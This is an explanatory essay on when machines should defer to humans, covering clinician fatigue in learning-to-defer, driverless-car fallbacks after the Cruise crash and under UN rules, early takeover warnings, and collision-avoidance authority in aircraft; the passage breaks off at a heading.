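CoDoC learns how accurate clinicians are at each AI score, but assumes that their accuracy stays the same all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at different times. Specificity was 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning, which means that false alarms rose from 173 to 283 for every 1,000 healthy women.

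Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule change over time. One version learns a separate rule for each point in a working session. Another adjusts the rule based on whether the expert's recent answers were right. Both send the expert more cases when she is doing well and fewer when her accuracy drops.

The researchers tested the idea on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy fell during each workday and partly recovered after the midday break. They measured how reliably the system scored an X-ray with a given finding higher than one without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adapting to the time of day raised this measure from 0.792 to 0.837 with a fatigue pattern taken from general radiology, and from 0.774 to 0.807 with one from emergency radiology. But the researchers exaggerated the swings in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare, so a hospital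 should expect smaller gains.

Another experiment replayed the answers of three people who had labeled everyday pictures. The version that tracks recent answers improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations based on the same people, most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern over a session. Withholding all feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

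Feedback matters more when a doctor departs from her usual pattern, which is likely in an emergency, but it may come too late. If a laboratory takes a week to confirm a diagnosis, the system can't use the result to detect that the doctor is struggling now. The system also learns about her only from the cases it sends her, so if it stops deferring because she is tired, it may not detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest that it could occasionally defer to her just to check.

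*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that accounts for how much work the doctor has already done. Training also keeps the share of cases deferred to the doctor between a set minimum and maximum. For example, limits of 55 and 65 percent leave about 40 percent of cases to the AI. These limits control the doctor's total workload over many cases, but they don't prevent 20 urgent cases from arriving in the same hour.

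A system that hands fewer cases to a tired doctor decides more of them itself. This is an improvement if the system's estimate of its own accuracy is right, but if the AI is failing too, fewer of its mistakes reach a person who could catch them. Mou and colleagues recommend that experts always be able to override the system, and say it must be tested with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

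### What carries over to urgent care

The comparison between doctor and machine on the same kind of case should also apply in urgent care. An emergency department has as much reason as a screening center to avoid sending cases to a doctor who is worse at them than the machine. It can also use CoDoC's check on past records to find out whether deferral would help.

A patient with sepsis can get worse while waiting for a doctor's decision, and the treatment that was right at noon may be inadequate by three. These systems are trained as if the right answer were the same whether the machine decides now or a doctor decides later, so the way they treat waiting cases does not carry over to urgent decisions. Montreuil and colleagues openly make a related assumption in their work on experts who charge fees, which is that buying an answer doesn't change the outcome, just as a forecast doesn't affect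 the weather.

DeSalvo and colleagues note that consulting an expert can cause delay, but for simplicity their analysis counts only errors. Mozannar and Sontag's penalty for asking an expert, c, can differ from case to case, so it could include the harm from delay. To predict that harm, the program needs data on what makes answers slow, such as the time of day and the number of cases already waiting. The training data would therefore have to include when each request went out and when the answer came back.

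Leaving out these times can reverse the choice. Suppose that, in some type of case, doctors are right about 90 percent of the time and the machine about 70 percent. A system trained only on accuracy would defer. But if doctors answer within an hour only 53 percent of the time, as with TREWS alerts, and are equally accurate whether fast or slow, the patient has a 48 percent chance of getting a correct answer from a doctor within the hour. If later answers are useless and nobody acts in the meantime, the machine should decide.

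Hospitals could collect the missing data without letting an AI decide anything. The AI would run in the background during emergency work and record what it would have done at each moment, while doctors treated patients as usual. Researchers could then compare its early decisions with the doctors' later ones and count how many patients had become sicker by the time a doctor answered.

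## What the machine should do while it waits

A machine has to do something while it waits for a human to answer, because the car is still on the road or the patient is still ill. It usually has to choose what to do without help. Stopping can cause harm, though designers often choose it because a stationary machine seems unable to do any more. A car standing in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or cause a crash behind it, and a rescuer who pauses chest compressions cuts off most of the blood flow to the patient's brain.

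### The choices

| What the machine does | When it works well | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | The problem is some way ahead and the machine can handle everything before it | The problem arrives before the answer |
| Slows down | The danger depends on speed | Traffic behind doesn't react in time |
| Takes a reversible step that buys time | The step helps whatever the answer is | The step can't be undone after all |
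| Stops | Movement is the main danger | The stopped machine is in somebody's way |
| Acts on its best guess at the deadline | It can still act as well as it could earlier | The guess is poor, or the good options have gone |

Slowing down gives people more time to answer and reduces the harm if they answer late. A car 100 meters from an obstacle reaches it in 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h, but in 12 seconds at 30 km/h. If the car still hits the obstacle, a collision at 30 km/h has 36 percent of the energy of one at 50 km/h. Slowing down also keeps the last choice in the table open for longer, because a slow car can steer around something that a fast one could only brake for.

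A nurse takes a reversible step when she draws blood while a doctor considers whether a patient has sepsis. The sample saves time if the doctor decides the patient has it and does little harm otherwise. Similarly, a program that is unsure whether to delete an archive can move it to a folder its owner can restore it from.

The right way to stop depends on what has gone wrong. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt immediately. The car's sensors still work well enough to guide it to the shoulder, but the shuttle can't detect what is ahead of it.

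### When the driver does not respond

International rules already combine several of these choices for cars whose driver may look away from the road. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. In the version that entered into force in January 2023, the car goes through these steps:

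1. It sends a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation), using a light together with a sound or a vibration.
2. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but normally it must not stop unless something in the road forces it to.
3. Within four seconds, it makes the request more insistent.
4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it starts to stop by itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

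The regulation calls this last step a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 meters per second squared. If it can change lanes safely, it heads for the place where stopping carries the least risk, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. It must not drive off again until a person operates the controls.

If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, the car brakes to a controlled stop, and the driver can still take over while it is braking. The ten seconds therefore differ from the time budgets in the simulator experiments, where a driver who didn't respond might hit something. The next table shows the time and distance the car needs to stop if it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 meters per second squared.

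| Speed | Time from request to standstill | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 14 s | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 17 s | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 19 s | 524 m |

By the earlier estimate for older drivers who were reading, about 1 percent would need more than ten seconds to take over but almost none would need more than fifteen, so most of the slow drivers could still take over while the car brakes. Slowing down early also shortens the stopping distance. If a car at 130 km/h loses 1 meter per second of speed every second while it waits, it needs about 396 meters to stop instead of 524.

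The regulation guarantees this much time only for events known in advance, such as the end of the highway. The car must then send its request early enough to stop before the event even if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a truck, the car must send the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may be too late to wait ten seconds for a response. So it must also be able to stop for a blocked lane without the driver's help, and brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure of the car or its automation, it may begin stopping immediately.

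A car may use the system above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the final maneuver. Slower systems may always stop in their own lane. This concession is reasonable in a traffic jam, where the vehicles behind are also moving slowly.

### The newer UN rules

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum approved a broader regulation for automated driving that includes cars with no driver. Manufacturers must make a documented case that their systems are safe, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, was not yet in force in early December. Countries have six months from July 30 to object, according to the United Nations notice (2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in January 2027.

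The new rules call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". This is more accurate than "minimal", since a stop can reduce one risk without reducing all the others. But the rules leave the choice of stop largely to the manufacturer. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Examples in the proposed guidance include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space.

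This flexibility is sensible because no single place is always best. It also means regulators need to learn when manufacturers choose badly. But SAE International's April 2026 comment, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), says the draft would not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached the required condition in an unsafe place. For example, a stop across the entrance to a fire station could count as a success.

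Governments are already discussing amendments. Summaries of their autumn 2026 papers on GlobalAutoRegs include a proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. If the driver isn't suitably engaged when the time for a handover runs out, the car would have to cancel the handover and stop. If there is too little time for a handover, the car would go straight to its fallback. This would spare drivers requests they have almost no chance of answering. Britain has raised the possibility of rules for what a vehicle does when it expects remote support and none comes.

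### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise. Cruise hired a law firm and an engineering firm, Exponent, to investigate, and published their findings (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines those findings into a single timeline.

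| Time since the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 s | Its left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
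| 5.8 s | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The robotaxi never recognized that a woman was underneath it. It stopped because its wheels were not turning properly. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software in the company's cars chose a response to each collision based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car fell back on pulling out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. A car that has scraped another vehicle should usually clear the lane, but one that has hit a pedestrian should stay still until somebody has checked underneath it.

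According to Exponent's analysis, the software wrongly pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop because it got the woman's position wrong. Just before the impact, the laser sensors it used to locate objects detected only her raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car rather than in front of it.

A second error then set the car moving. It was already in the lane nearest the curb, which met the location requirement for pulling over, so it didn't need to move. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software classified the spot as unacceptable.

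To guard against classification errors, Cruise's designers had the software treat everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian after a collision, so losing track of what the woman was didn't change the car's response. They hadn't included a similar safeguard against errors about her location.

The company also had graded fallbacks for faults in the car itself. With a trivial fault, the car could finish its shift. With more serious ones, it would finish its current trip under tighter limits, pull over, or slow down gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. If the main driving system failed completely, the car would stop quickly in its lane. But Exponent found no broken part or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so these fallbacks gave no grounds for caution at the moment of impact. A similar scale for how well the car could perceive its surroundings might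 have kept it still, since it had just hit something it could no longer identify.

### How sure the car had to be

The costs of the two responses were very unequal. Suppose that blocking a lane while somebody checks the scene costs 1 unit, and that driving off with a person under the car costs 10,000. If p is the probability that somebody is there, the car should stay still whenever

10,000p > 1

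which means whenever p is above 1 in 10,000. A car that pulls over after registering a side impact would need to be wrong about such impacts less often than that. An ordinary "most likely" judgment is far too weak a basis for moving.

Road experience alone was unlikely to reveal the problem. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, it estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such collisions happen at random, a fleet has a 61 to 95 percent chance of driving that far without one. But a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would average one to ten a year. Designers have to look for these cases by simulating collisions and giving the software wrong information about them.

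Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash. Koopman recommends more generally that no vehicle move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who may be under it. He also thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified, even if it holds up traffic.

Koopman suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the road quickly. The worry about blocked streets was legitimate, but a short wait here would have done very little harm. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps.

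The remote staff might not have given the right instruction. Twenty minutes later, Cruise still classified the crash as minor, based on what they had reported. Waiting would have given a person the chance to prevent the dragging, but staff would also have needed a firm rule to keep the car still after any collision with a pedestrian. When rescuers arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

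### When the stopped car is the problem

NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars on July 8, 2026, about cars it had documented blocking ambulances and firefighters, driving straight into active emergency scenes, or failing to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Stopping sooner would help keep cars out of emergency scenes, but it could make the blockages worse.

NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison calls the failure to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the equipment works as designed but the design isn't good enough. The term also describes the Cruise crash. Morrison rejects the excuse that emergencies are rare "edge cases", and points out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail. In the letter, NHTSA told companies to make the problem a priority and to expect meetings with the agency by the end of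 the month, and threatened enforcement against developers that don't address significant safety concerns.

The letter doesn't set a maximum time for clearing the way, or specify what a car should do if its remote staff don't answer. More detailed advice may come from a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance that NHTSA opened on July 31. The GlobalAutoRegs summary lists emergency responders, remote assistance and behavior after a crash among the possible chapters.

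A car can't follow both NHTSA's letter and Koopman's advice if it treats every stop alike. A car that has just hit something should stay put, even with a siren behind it, until somebody has checked underneath. If it has stopped only because it can't interpret a road closure, and its sensors show clear space beside it, it can creep aside for an ambulance. The software therefore has to record why the car stopped and use that to determine how readily it moves again.

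### Pauses in chest compressions

Researchers have measured the effects of a harmful pause in medicine, although in this case people wait for a machine. When someone's heart stops, a rescuer pushes on the chest to keep some blood moving. An automated defibrillator reads the heart's rhythm through pads on the skin and determines whether an electric shock could restart a normal beat. Compressions disturb the reading, so the device normally prompts the rescuer to stop during the analysis. Blood flow drops almost at once and takes time to build up again after compressions resume.

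In *Perishock Pause* (2011), Cheskes, Schmicker and colleagues studied 815 people who had a cardiac arrest outside a hospital with a rhythm that a shock can treat. If chest compressions had stopped for at least 20 seconds before the shock, the odds of survival were 53 percent lower than if they had stopped for less than 10. If 30 percent of patients survived after a short pause, for example, that reduction in odds would mean about 17 percent survived after a long one.

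The researchers didn't assign pauses at random, so part of the difference could reflect less skilled crews or harder cases. But they found no significant link between survival and the length of the pause after the shock. If slow crews explained the whole difference, we would expect longer pauses after the shock to go with worse survival too.

Designers can shorten the pause without giving up the check. One way is to charge the defibrillator while chest compressions continue. *Safety and efficacy of defibrillator charging during ongoing chest compressions* (Edelson, Robertson-Dick and colleagues, 2010) reports that in the hospitals studied, the median pause before a shock was 2.6 seconds when staff charged the device during compressions and 13.3 seconds when they didn't.

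Some automated devices also filter out the disturbance from compressions, so they can start reading the rhythm while the rescuer is still working. Filtering can make the reading less reliable, so the device prompts the rescuer to pause for a clean one, but only if the first result is unclear. Other machines that have to wait can likewise prepare as much as possible before interrupting anything useful, and call for a full stop only when it is needed.

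### Three questions for any fallback

A designer can test a proposed fallback by asking whether it is still safe if the machine has misread the scene, if the wait lasts an hour, and if a thousand machines do the same thing at once.

To plan for the machine misreading its situation, the designer can list every assumption behind its choice of fallback, then suppose that each one is false. Cruise's software relied on at least three false assumptions: that the impact was on the side, that the car had not yet reached the outer lane, and that nothing was underneath. Going through such a list would have forced a designer to consider what the car would do with a person under it.

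Testing a design against an hour's wait is useful because designers tend to picture a short one. If a driver has a stroke, a car that follows Regulation 157 stops and stays where it is until somebody comes. That is acceptable on a wide shoulder, but in a fast lane at night, the risk of a crash from behind grows with every minute. The car needs a way to call for help, and people at the scene need a quick way to move it, which the police officer in Austin lacked.

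The number of machines matters most when they stop for the same reason, an effect that tests of a single machine will not show. A thousand cars that each stop for three minutes a day, at random times, leave an average of about two standing in the street at any moment. If one event stops them all, such as San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, a thousand can be standing at once, and all of them may ask the same few people for help.

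| Fallback for a driverless car | If it has misread the scene | If it lasts an hour | If a thousand cars do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Little added harm at first, unless somebody needs the lane | Blocks traffic and risks a crash from behind | Can close much of a city's road network |
| Pull over to the curb | Can injure someone the car has not detected | Usually harmless | Curb space runs out |
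| Continue slowly | Can take the car farther into danger | Gives the car an hour of chances to make another mistake | Slows traffic but keeps it moving |
| Drive to a parking lot | Involves the most driving on a wrong reading | Harmless | Parking lots fill up |

None of these options passes all three tests, but a car can use them in sequence. If the car has misread the scene, stopping in the lane is safest for the first few seconds, but the curb is a better place to wait for an hour. After a collision, the car should therefore stay still until a person has checked around and beneath it, and only then move out of the lane. If nobody answers, it should move only in ways that people have authorized in advance.

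## Asking before the case becomes urgent

If a machine asks a person early enough to get an answer before a decision is due, it doesn't have to choose between waiting and acting alone. Such a question is a pre-emptive query. The drawbacks are that the person has to consider situations that may never arise, and her answer may be out of date when one does.

A pre-emptive query can take three forms. An early warning alerts a person that she may soon be needed, without asking her to decide anything. For example, a car may tell its driver to watch the road because a pedestrian crossing is ahead. An early question concerns a particular decision the machine will probably face, such as which side of a parked fire engine to pass. With instructions agreed in advance, people tell the machine what to do in a whole class of cases ("if X, do Y") before any particular case arises.

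A warning gives the driver time to put down her tablet and look up, but she still has to decide when the situation arises. An early question lets her decide sooner. With instructions in advance, nobody has to answer at the time, but whoever writes them has to judge cases without seeing them.

### How Waymo's cars ask

Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Markey describes how the company's cars ask for help early, when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help. The request goes to an available agent certified for that kind of task, which may be as simple as checking whether the car is empty or as complex as suggesting a path around an obstacle. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and making its own decisions, and it can delay following the agent's advice. In one of the company's videos, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

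A car that requests help early doesn't have to stop first. Motional's cars typically get help when they are stationary or moving very slowly, so each request is more likely to hold up traffic. A Waymo traveling at 50 km/h that requests help 200 meters before an obstacle has about 14 seconds to get an answer before reaching it.

The car usually resolves its question before the agent answers. This keeps traffic moving, but no human answer has guided the car's decision. Asking even when the car is confident, which Waymo calls a "helpful safety redundancy", helps only if the answer arrives before the car acts. If the car is confidently wrong and resolves its question after two seconds, an agent who would have corrected it after four can't help. Waymo could measure how often this happens by having agents answer a sample of the withdrawn questions anyway and comparing their answers with what the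 cars did.

The questions also take up agents' attention, and figures in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put an upper limit on how much. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drive more than four million miles a week. Together the agents work about 11,800 hours a week, or at most 10.6 seconds per mile driven. If each request took an agent ten seconds, the cars could send no more than about one per mile, even if agents never rested and had no other duties. The true rate is probably far lower.

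Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often people intervene. Waymo withheld its figures as trade secrets, saying only that improvements had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that such numbers aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Aurora said that the frequency varies.

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most of them alone. This is fair, because a company that programs its cars to request help when they are even slightly uncertain will report more requests than a company whose cars rarely detect their own uncertainty, and the first company may well be safer. But outsiders could tell precautionary requests from real dependence on people if companies also published how many requests a human agent had begun to look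 at and how many answers changed what the car did.

### Early warnings to drivers

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about half a second sooner when they could anticipate a request, for instance because requests came on a regular schedule or the weather was getting worse, though only a few of the experiments they pooled tested this.

A deliberate warning seems to have a similar effect. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), which applies lessons from driving to drone control, describes an experiment by van der Heiden and others in which drivers heard an alert 20 seconds before the takeover request. They braked sooner, and their heart rates rose less. Ma and Zhang also found that drivers were more aware of the situation, less stressed and better at taking over when the warning came in two stages instead of one.

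The most detailed results come from *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). In a simulator, a car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h while its driver played a game on a tablet. Each drive included five pedestrian crossings, and at two of them people stepped out from behind a truck or a bus stop. The car sent a takeover request five seconds before it would have hit them. In one version of the system, the car also said "Please monitor" at every crossing, seven seconds before a takeover request would come, whether or not anyone was there.

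| Measure | With early warning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Driver already watching the road when the takeover request came | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases |
| Average time of first hand on the wheel | 0.38 s before the request | 2.64 s after it |
| Average start of braking | 1.86 s after the request | 2.30 s after it |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |

With the warning, drivers put their hands on the wheel three seconds earlier but braked only 0.44 seconds earlier, or about six meters sooner at that speed. A designer who measured only hand movements would greatly overestimate the benefit. The warning had few drawbacks in this experiment. Drivers braked needlessly at only one of 114 empty crossings, they rated the workload lower, and 31 of 38 preferred the system with the warning.

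The warning could come so early because it relied on a map. Sensors can't detect a pedestrian behind a truck, but a map can show a crossing long before the car reaches it. The same method should work for road construction and difficult intersections, but not for a load that falls off a truck.

In a final drive, the car gave the early warning but no takeover request, as might happen if its sensors missed the pedestrians. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and said afterward that they had expected the request. They had learned from the earlier drives that a request would come whenever it was needed, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem. But a driver who uses such a system every day would learn the same thing. The car needs to make clear that "please monitor" means the driver may have to act without any further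 signal.

### How early is too early

In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) varied the gap between the two messages. Their 32 drivers, aged 19 to 26, played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove at 100 km/h. They heard "attention please" and then, 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds later, "take over please", which came seven seconds before a hazard.

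Drivers were best prepared when there was a 5-second gap between "attention please" and the request to take over. They took over faster after 5 or 7 seconds than after 3 or 9, and rated these gaps as more appropriate. Three seconds may be too short to get ready, and after nine a driver's attention may have drifted again. Drivers who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and stress, tended to take over at once, before they understood the scene, and longer gaps helped them understand it. There was no other traffic near the hazards, and "attention please" always led to a takeover. On a real road, the warning would often not lead to one, so drivers might respond to it less readily.

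A longer gap may work if the early message gives people something to think about. In a study described in the drone paper, people generally preferred to get an explanation of the problem 30 seconds before the critical moment and the takeover request 15 seconds before it, rather than both together. But their preferences don't show which system is safer.

Huang and Pitts (2022), in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, warn that if a car asks the driver to take over too early, the driver may dismiss the request as a false alarm or forget it. They infer this from earlier research on warnings. Their own experiment compared only lead times of 4 and 7 seconds, and drivers handled the car more smoothly with 7. So there is good reason to think that a request can come too early, but little evidence on how early is too early. A car can reduce the risk by making its early message sound different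 from its urgent one, so that a driver who hears the early message and sees an empty road doesn't conclude that the urgent signal is unreliable.

### What an early question is worth

A late question goes out only when the situation has arisen, whereas an early one costs the person's time even if it never does. Let p be the probability that the situation arises, V the value of having a good answer in hand, and s the share of answers that are stale, meaning out of date, by the time the machine needs them. If a stale answer is worth nothing, the early question is worth

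p × (1 − s) × V

Suppose the situation arises 10 percent of the time, a good answer is worth 15 units, and one answer in five is out of date. Asking in advance is then worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 15 = 1.2 units, so the machine should ask only if the burden on the person answering is less than that. A machine that already faced the decision and could get the same answer instantly would gain the full 15 units.

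Whether it is better to ask early or wait depends on how long an urgent answer would take. Suppose a question takes operator time worth 0.5 units, and each second of delay in an urgent case causes a loss of 2 units.

| Average wait for an urgent answer | Net value of asking only if the situation arises | Net value of asking early |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 4 s | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 6 s | 0.25 | 0.70 |
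| 8 s | 0 (not worth asking) | 0.70 |

Asking early becomes the better choice once an urgent answer would take more than 3.75 seconds, so a company with very fast operators has less reason to make its cars ask early than a company with slow ones. But early questions add to operators' workload, and if this slows urgent answers, asking early can seem more useful than it is.

The value of asking also changes as the situation develops. A car 300 meters from a stopped truck may estimate a 10 percent chance that it will need help to pass. At 150 meters, with the truck's hazard lights now visible, the estimate may be 50 percent, which raises the value of asking from 1.2 units to 6. The operator's answer will also be based on more recent information. The best time to ask is therefore usually the last moment that still gives even a slow operator enough time to respond.

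### Instructions for a whole class of cases

Medicine has long used instructions given in advance. Under a standing order, a paramedic can give adrenaline to someone with a severe allergic reaction without first phoning a doctor. In an advance directive, a patient writes down which treatments she would want if she could no longer speak for herself.

Standing orders tend to fit the case better than patients' directives do. Doctors write standing orders for common emergencies with recognizable signs, and can revise them after seeing how they worked. A patient usually writes her directive before she has the illness it will apply to. If she refuses a ventilator "if there is no reasonable hope of recovery", and later has pneumonia that she might survive, her doctors still have to decide whether her chance of recovery counts as reasonable hope. Often they will ask her family, which causes the delay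 the directive was meant to avoid. Many people also use a directive to name someone to decide for them, and doctors then have to reach that person.

Driverless cars follow such instructions too. May Mobility's vehicles have a set of pre-approved driving behaviors, and staff have to approve a choice only if it may take the vehicle outside that set. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. This is a good rule for a scraped bumper, but the Cruise crash showed that it needs an exception for pedestrians.

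An instruction given in advance can quickly become less useful. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, only about 6 percent did, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. A good instruction about obstacles could have settled most of the questions in 2022 but would settle very few now. As a system improves, the remaining questions are likely to be more varied and harder to anticipate.

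An instruction can also do more harm than a single bad answer, because the machine will apply it repeatedly. Suppose writing one carefully takes 200 units and the situation arises 100 times a year. The instruction fits 60 of those cases and saves 15 units in each, for a total of 900. In each of the other 40, it leads to a mistake that loses 30 units, for a total of 1,200.

| Cases in which the instruction doesn't fit | Net value in the first year |
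|---|---|
| The machine recognizes all 40 and doesn't apply it | +700 |
| The machine recognizes 20 | +100 |
| The machine recognizes none | −500 |

In this example, whether the instruction is worth having depends on how well the machine can tell when it doesn't apply. It is therefore worth working on the conditions for following an instruction as well as the action it prescribes. A company can also estimate beforehand how well a proposed instruction fits the cases it is meant for, by running it on recorded cases and asking reviewers with plenty of time whether it would have led to the right action in each.

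### Answers that go out of date

Machines should attach an expiry time to each kind of answer, because an answer about a closed street may be good for hours while one about a pedestrian may be wrong within a second. Suppose that half of all answers about a certain kind of scene are out of date after 30 seconds, and that scenes change at a steady rate. Then one in five will be out of date after about 10 seconds, and one in twenty after about 2 seconds. If a designer can tolerate only one stale answer in twenty, the car has to discard any answer more than two seconds old, which makes early questions about such scenes nearly useless.

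The tolerable share depends on what a stale answer does. The earlier example gave it a value of zero, which assumes the car recognizes a stale answer and ignores it. If the car instead acts on the stale answer and does 30 units of harm, the value of asking falls from 1.2 units to 0.6. At 60 units of harm, it falls to zero.

The car should also check the scene again just before it acts. Motional's cars do this, and will not carry out a plan if an object is in the path, whatever the agent suggested. Zoox, another robotaxi developer, told Senator Markey that its vehicles would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the operator's view of the scene was out of date. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, which the company describes as part of its cybersecurity.

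A second check helps less when the car couldn't interpret the scene, as with the school bus in Austin. The operator can make the check more useful by stating what her answer depends on. "Pass on the left while the oncoming lane is empty" is safer than "pass on the left" because it names a condition the car can check. If the answer depends on something the car can't check, the car should treat the answer as valid for only a very short time.

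### Needless questions and alarm fatigue

People who receive many alerts that turn out to need no action respond more slowly or less thoroughly, and sometimes not at all. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue, and sepsis alerts that clinicians mostly disagree with could easily cause it. Early questions almost inevitably make the problem worse, because the earlier a question comes, the less likely it is that the situation it concerns will arise.

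*Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a classic demonstration by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He told people that they would receive an electric shock in three minutes. They could weaken it by pressing a pedal, which cost them money. Then he canceled the shock. When he repeated the procedure, people pressed the pedal less often and started later. Their efforts recovered after a warning turned out to be true.

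The researchers looked for the same pattern in video of the pedestrian-crossing experiment. Every driver looked up after every warning, but not all of them got their hands and feet ready to take over. Among those who had already had two needless warnings, three of six moved their hands into a better position at the third, and none of four moved a foot closer to the pedals. Among those who had already had to take over twice, all three prepared their hands and all four prepared their feet. The numbers differ because the cameras didn't always capture both hands and feet. These groups are tiny, so the result is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to judge compliance by eye movements alone.

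Drivers would need much more patience in real traffic than in the experiment, where two warnings in five led to a takeover. If a commuter passes 20 crossings a day and has to take over at one in 500, she will hear a useful warning about once every 25 days, with 499 needless ones in between.

People are more forgiving of a needless alarm if they can see the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lees and Lee that compared false alarms, which come from detection errors, with unnecessary ones, where the threat is real but goes away by itself. Drivers braked more often and slowed down more when the alarms were unnecessary than when they were false. A "crossing ahead" warning should therefore keep drivers' trust longer than an unexplained chime, even if both are needless equally often.

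Designers can also cut the number of questions. A machine should withdraw a question as soon as it no longer needs the answer, ideally before anyone starts reading. Designers can use records to find the kinds of question that almost always get the same answer and replace some of them with instructions, though a rare exception may be the case the question was meant to catch. They should reduce approval prompts in software agents in the same way.

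Batching, or asking an operator several questions at once, saves her the time of taking in each scene separately. If 30 cars are heading for the same closed street and each question takes 12 seconds, answering them one by one takes six minutes, while one answer for all of them takes 12 seconds. But one wrong answer would misdirect all 30 cars, so each car still has to check its own surroundings, and a second operator should perhaps confirm any answer that goes to so many. Waiting to form a batch also delays the first questions. The delay is harmless when the cars are still a mile away, but a car that has already reached the closed street should get its answer at once.

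## When the machine should act first and report afterwards

In some emergencies, a machine can't get a human's approval in time. A fighter pilot who has fainted in a dive can't answer, and two airliners on a collision course may have half a minute left. People can prepare by giving a machine standing authority to take a defined action. Airliners, fighter aircraft and nuclear plants have relied on such authority for years. The Boeing 737 MAX relied on it too, and its automatic action led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

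### Collision avoidance in airliners

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, uses their replies to track their distance and altitude, and estimates the time until their closest approach about once a second. The first alert, a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic"), comes 20 to 48 seconds before that moment, according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The pilots look for the other aircraft and get ready, but must not maneuver yet.

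If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Pilots are expected to start responding within five seconds.

People have delegated the decision to TCAS, but in most aircraft the pilot still moves the controls. Some Airbus models can fly the maneuver automatically. The crew doesn't ask the controller first, and reports the maneuver afterwards.

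### The Überlingen collision

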